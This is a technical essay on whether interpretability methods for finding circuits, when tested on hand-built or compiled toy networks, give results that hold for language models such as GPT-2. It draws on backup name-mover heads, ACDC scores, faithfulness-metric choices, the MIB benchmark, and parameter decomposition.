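The right definition depends on what a method is meant to find. A search for a complete circuit should return every contributing part, and ROC area against that list is a fair score. A search for the smallest faithful circuit should pass if it returns any minimal sufficient set. In the five-edge example, if A, B and C feed an OR gate and a search gives A a score of 1 and every other edge 0, its ROC area against the complete list is 2/3, because A scores higher than both unused edges and the other four pairs are ties. The same result is correct for a search for a minimal sufficient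 set, because A alone is one.

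## Whether results on synthetic circuits hold for language models

Researchers usually justify tests on hand-built networks by arguing that a method that can't find a known circuit among a handful of parts is unlikely to find an unknown one among thousands. Success on a hand-built network is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a language model, because the method may rely on something that only the hand-built network has, such as activations that are mostly zero.

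Even a method's failure on a toy network may not matter in practice, because the structure that caused it may never occur in language models. OR gates may be such a structure. ACDC, HISP and SP each missed at least one of the two heads feeding the OR gate in the toy transformer. But *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that edge attribution patching, a later gradient method, works very well on language models despite being no better at finding OR gates.

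Perhaps OR gates are rare in the tasks that people study. Or perhaps the tests on language models can't detect the omission, since a circuit with only one of two redundant parts still gives the right output. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether language models contain redundant parts.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues found such parts while checking their circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the last step of that circuit, three "Name Mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Most other types of head also had several copies, so the researchers wondered whether they had missed any. They knocked out all three Name Movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%.

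They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the output and picked the eight strongest, which they called Backup Name Movers. Only four of these had closely resembled the Name Movers in the undamaged model. Of the others, two had copied both names equally, one had mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

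The backups behave much like the second input to an OR gate. Let A mean that the Name Movers work and B that the backups can copy the name. The backups take over only when the Name Movers are off, so the output is A OR (B AND NOT A), which has the same truth table as A OR B. In both cases, if B is true, removing A alone leaves the output at 1. But the backups are inactive while the Name Movers work (preemption), whereas both inputs to an ordinary OR gate can be active at once (overdetermination), so a method that scores components by their activity would have more trouble with the backups.

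The feed-forward layers showed a similar pattern. Removing any one of them, except the first, left GPT-2 able to do the task, but removing all the layers after the first made it fail. Single removals miss this joint contribution, as they do for OR and majority. When Chen and colleagues later removed pairs of edges in GPT-2, the results also closely matched the definition of an OR gate.

Wang and colleagues also found partial cancellation. Two "Negative Name Mover" heads lower the score of the correct name, so patching them raises the logit difference. ACDC never found these heads when it used logit difference as its metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges, including some from heads the original study had not reported.

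Redundancy can mislead people as well as algorithms. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that had no backup or negative heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. They could detect the missing heads only by removing parts of the circuit. Even the larger circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which they searched for the sets of heads whose removal did the most damage. The circuit's logit difference was then as much as 3.09 away from the model's.

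This makes failures on toy OR gates relevant to at least one language model. But Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to favour exact duplicates, and they expect more redundancy when researchers study only a narrow subset of the training data. Heads that look interchangeable on sentences about two people may have different functions on other text.

### ACDC on compiled programs and on GPT-2

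A synthetic test can also mislead researchers about how to use a method. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* compares three searches on two Tracr-compiled programs and three language tasks. One program computes the proportion of "x" tokens so far, and the other reverses a list. Their circuits have 10 and 15 edges. The language tasks are the names task and the year task in GPT-2 small, and completing Python documentation in a four-layer model.

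The table gives the area under the ROC curve for edges. "Corrupted" means removed edges received activations from a corrupted input, and "zero" means they received zeros. The searches used squared distance as the metric for the compiled programs and KL divergence for the language tasks.

| Task | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero | SP, corrupted | SP, zero | HISP, corrupted | HISP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
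| Tracr, proportion | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, reversal | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Names | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| Years | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

With activations set to zero, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. With corrupted activations, it scored 0.200 on the reversal program, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. On the names task, however, ACDC did better with corrupted activations (0.869) than with zeros (0.539). Choosing a procedure by its results on the compiled programs would have led to ACDC with zeros, but HISP did better than that on the names task, despite having the lowest score with zeros on both programs.

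A likely reason is that replacing activations with zeros changes little in a compiled transformer, where most activations are already zero, but disturbs the averages that later parts of GPT-2 may rely on. Using corrupted inputs on the compiled programs fails to reveal the parts of a circuit that depend only on a token's position, because position is the same in the original and corrupted inputs. The researchers could recover those parts only by randomising the position information in the corrupted run.

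The choice of metric made a similar difference. On the names task with corrupted activations, ACDC's area fell from 0.869 with KL divergence to 0.589 with logit difference, and on the year task it fell from 0.853 with KL divergence to 0.461 with the task's own metric.

The scores for GPT-2 also mean less than those for the compiled programs, because the reference circuits came from earlier manual studies. The researchers admit this ground truth is "not 100% reliable". For the names task, they turned Wang and colleagues' diagram of groups of heads into a list of 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the groups linked to it. An area of 0.869 therefore measures agreement with Wang and colleagues' interpretation, which may be incomplete.

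In the documentation task, some of the disagreements seem to have come from errors in the original circuit. ACDC found a head that was missing from it, and the people who had described the circuit later added that head to improve the circuit's performance. ACDC also left out two of the original heads that turned out to be irrelevant to the task.

The researchers also ran a check that needs no reference circuit. They shuffled the weights of trained models, which destroyed the behaviour but preserved properties such as the average size of the activations, and ran the searches again. HISP and SP with zeros, and to some extent SP with corrupted activations, still found subgraphs that moved the shuffled network's output towards the original's. This suggests that these methods are more likely to report circuits that don't exist.

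### Six choices in a faithfulness test

If the reference circuit is unreliable, researchers can judge a circuit by its faithfulness instead. But faithfulness also depends on how they remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
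- whether to remove nodes, edges or whole paths
- which value to put in place of a removed activation
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. In their experiments on existing circuits, including the names circuit, small, reasonable-looking changes in method often led to very different faithfulness scores.

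A circuit's measured performance can depend on whether the test removes nodes or edges. Removing a node affects every later part that reads from it, while removing an edge affects only one. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of edges but tested it by removing nodes, which leaves in place many connections that the circuit doesn't include. On the task used to study the documentation circuit, the full model's mean logit difference was 0.48. It fell to −0.62 with the circuit's heads and all 464 connections among them, and to −1.6 with only the 37 connections that the original researchers thought mattered.

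As in the small XOR network, corrupting everything outside the circuit is a stricter test than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run, because restoring it lets the clean signal reach the output through connections that the circuit leaves out.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Building the network by hand doesn't remove this problem, since the chosen circuits in *InterpBench* also passed when the parts outside them were set to their average activations and failed when those parts were set to zero.

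### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A shared benchmark can at least hold these choices fixed while the search methods vary. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt. If the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, for instance, the circuit has to rank the right name above a random name, which is a different task from choosing between the two people in the sentence.

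The benchmark covers the names task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model, trained as in *InterpBench*, implements a known circuit for the names task, so the benchmark allows a direct comparison between a synthetic test and real models.

For the language models, the score starts from the faithfulness of a circuit C:

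f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes and summarises the results with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best.

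Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 6 for a circuit being tested, perhaps because that circuit leaves out negative heads. Then f = (6 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1.5. The excess of 0.5 over the full model's value of 1 improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether a circuit reproduces the model.

The next table compares some of the methods on the names task. EAP is edge attribution patching. The two EAP-IG versions average the gradient over several steps, one changing the inputs and the other the activations. Information flow routes use no patching and keep an edge when the output of one part closely matches the input of the next. A dash means the researchers could not run the method on that model.

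| Method | Known circuit, ROC area (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Gemma-2, CMD | Llama-3.1, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
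| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Exact edge patching is a counterexample to the one-sided argument. It did worse than random scores on the known circuit but had the best result on GPT-2. On Qwen-2.5 it did badly, as expected from its result on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it tests each edge separately, so its results may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

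A method that does well on a known circuit may still do badly on language models. Information flow routes scored 0.71 on the known circuit, the same as EAP-IG with inputs, but did much worse on every language model, and worse than random on Llama-3.1. EAP also did better with average values than with counterfactual ones on the known circuit, but better with counterfactual values on all four language models. Part of that advantage on the language models comes from the scoring, since CMD itself uses counterfactual values.

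Ten methods and variants have published scores on the known circuit and on both of the smaller language models. These scores give a rank correlation between the known circuit and the names task of about 0.6 for Qwen-2.5 and about −0.1 for GPT-2. Excluding exact edge patching raises the GPT-2 correlation to about 0.3. These correlations come from one synthetic model and one task, so they are only a rough guide, but they don't support using the synthetic score to choose among the better methods.

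EAP-IG with inputs did best overall across the language models and tasks, though later entries improved on it in some cases. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three teams on a private test set. One of the teams, Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a trained edge mask. This gave the highest CPR on the names task in GPT-2, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with inputs. A CPR of 2.43 means that f averaged more than twice its value for the full model, so these circuits exaggerate the behaviour. The team submitted results only for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5.

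The strongest CMD results came from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They recalculated each edge's score on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for strong positive edges, and replaced greedy selection with integer programming, which searches for the best set of edges as a whole. Their CMD on the names task was between 0.01 and 0.04 on all four models. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it was 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

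A method that scores whole paths from input to output did well on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 on the names task, but scored 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. So even a result on one language model may not hold for another. Arad and colleagues list no scores on the known circuit for any of these new methods, so readers cannot compare how the methods perform on synthetic circuits and on language models.

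Two papers from 2026 continue work on the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients, on Llama-3.1 and reports that it works well both for edges between large modules and for finer features. *Matryoshka attribution* reports higher average CPR than the baselines its researchers tuned, and extends the benchmark to individual neurons and to features from sparse autoencoders.

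### Parameter decomposition

Developers can also use toy networks to improve a method before applying it to a language model. Researchers have done this with parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple components, only a few of which should be necessary for any one input. Versions published in 2025 recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms spread over several neurons. Researchers then applied the approach to a small transformer trained on an artificial copying task and to one layer of GPT-2 small.

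Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the next step and decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of a column and a row of numbers, plus a small remainder.
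2. Train a second network to give each of these subcomponents an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish.
4. Penalise any change in the model's output, and also penalise high importance values so that few subcomponents count as necessary.

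The multipliers in the third step are partly random and partly chosen to do as much damage as possible. The deliberately damaging multipliers are the main addition to the 2025 method, which used only random ones. Braun and colleagues added them because no one had checked whether the earlier decompositions would survive a deliberate attempt to break them.

Removing any combination of the unimportant parts must leave the output unchanged. If two parts cancel each other, removing both has no effect but removing only one changes the output, so both must count as important. This requirement prevents two extra nodes that cancel each other from going unnoticed.

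When three components feed a parity gate at 111, the requirement implies that all three must count as important. If only one did, removing just one of the other two would change the output. The requirement therefore rules out the one-input parity circuit that passed Wang and colleagues' completeness test. For OR, only one input needs to count as important, because the output stays at 1 whatever happens to the others. For majority, two are enough. The penalty on importance favours these smaller sets, so by this reasoning VPD would handle cancellation correctly but could still leave out redundant parts.

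Braun and colleagues report that VPD gave a better tradeoff between the number of active parts and accuracy than transcoders, which replace parts of a model with simpler functions. VPD also found computations shared between attention heads, and they used it to edit how the model predicts emoticons. These results are good evidence that a method developed on toy models can be useful on a real one, but weaker evidence that the parts VPD found are the language model's true mechanisms, because there are no known mechanisms to check them against. The successful edit partly makes up for this, since it tested a prediction about what would happen if specific weights changed.

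### Weights that do nothing useful

In the hand-built Boolean networks, every nonzero weight has a purpose. Trained language models also have interference weights, which are side effects of fitting many connections into a small space. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) demonstrates them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

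The model has 4,096 tokens but represents each one with 256 numbers. Multiplying the matrices that write and read these numbers gives the direct effect of each token on each possible next token. The researchers call each such effect a virtual weight. Across tokens, positions, features and outputs, the model has about 331 million virtual weights, roughly a hundred times its number of parameters. These weights can't all vary independently, so adjusting one changes others.

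The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It remains because other parts of the model outweigh it. Someone reading the circuit from the largest weights would find a strong connection that has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. In an earlier toy model with a known circuit, helpfulness had predicted which weights belonged to the circuit. In the trained transformer, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while both large and small weights included helpful and harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about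 0.01, from around 3.3.

The measure carried over from the toy model, but it did not produce a circuit that a person could read. About 48% of a sample of virtual weights had a positive average helpfulness, which would leave well over a hundred million in the whole model. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness might take only about 2.4% of the weights, but that is still more than the original number of parameters.

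The same transformer contained a cancellation that would mislead an observer. One feature responded to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs came from position in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled at every position, leaving a roughly constant total. The direct input from the token itself distinguished line breaks from other white space. White-space tokens had the feature's strongest negative weights, so the feature needed much more input through attention to activate on them. A Boolean test of cancellation is a reasonable model of the two position inputs, although these were continuous and did not cancel completely.

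### Graded signals, scale and natural text

Graded signals make other Boolean tests less exact. The Name Movers' average attention to the right name was 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more strongly their output favored it. Removing them had a small effect, whereas removing a redundant input to an OR gate has none. Whether a search keeps such a component therefore depends on the search's threshold, which is not a problem when every effect is either 0 or 1.

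A method that does well on a small model may be too slow or need too much memory to run on a larger one. The compiled circuits used to test ACDC had at most 15 edges, while its graph of GPT-2 small had 32,923. On the benchmark, exact patching and a method that trains a mask over all the edges were among the best on GPT-2. On Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, exact patching was too slow because it has to test every edge, and the mask method ran out of memory.

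A researcher can also test a three-bit network on all eight possible inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 15 sentence templates, and their circuit describes its behaviour only on those. They used the circuit to predict that GPT-2 would make more mistakes if the right name appeared a second time, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day." GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. An extra mention of the wrong name had no such effect. However, some heads also attended to the repeated name in a way that the original analysis did not cover.

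For natural tasks, researchers also have to guess the algorithm. The benchmark's second part uses the interchange test to check whether a model has an internal variable for a proposed step. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues looked for the digit that people carry from the ones to the tens. No method did better than chance in Gemma-2, and the best result at any layer in Llama-3.1 was 66%. The models may add numbers in some other way, or they may carry the digit in a form that the methods could not detect. Without a known circuit, researchers cannot tell from the low scores which explanation is right.
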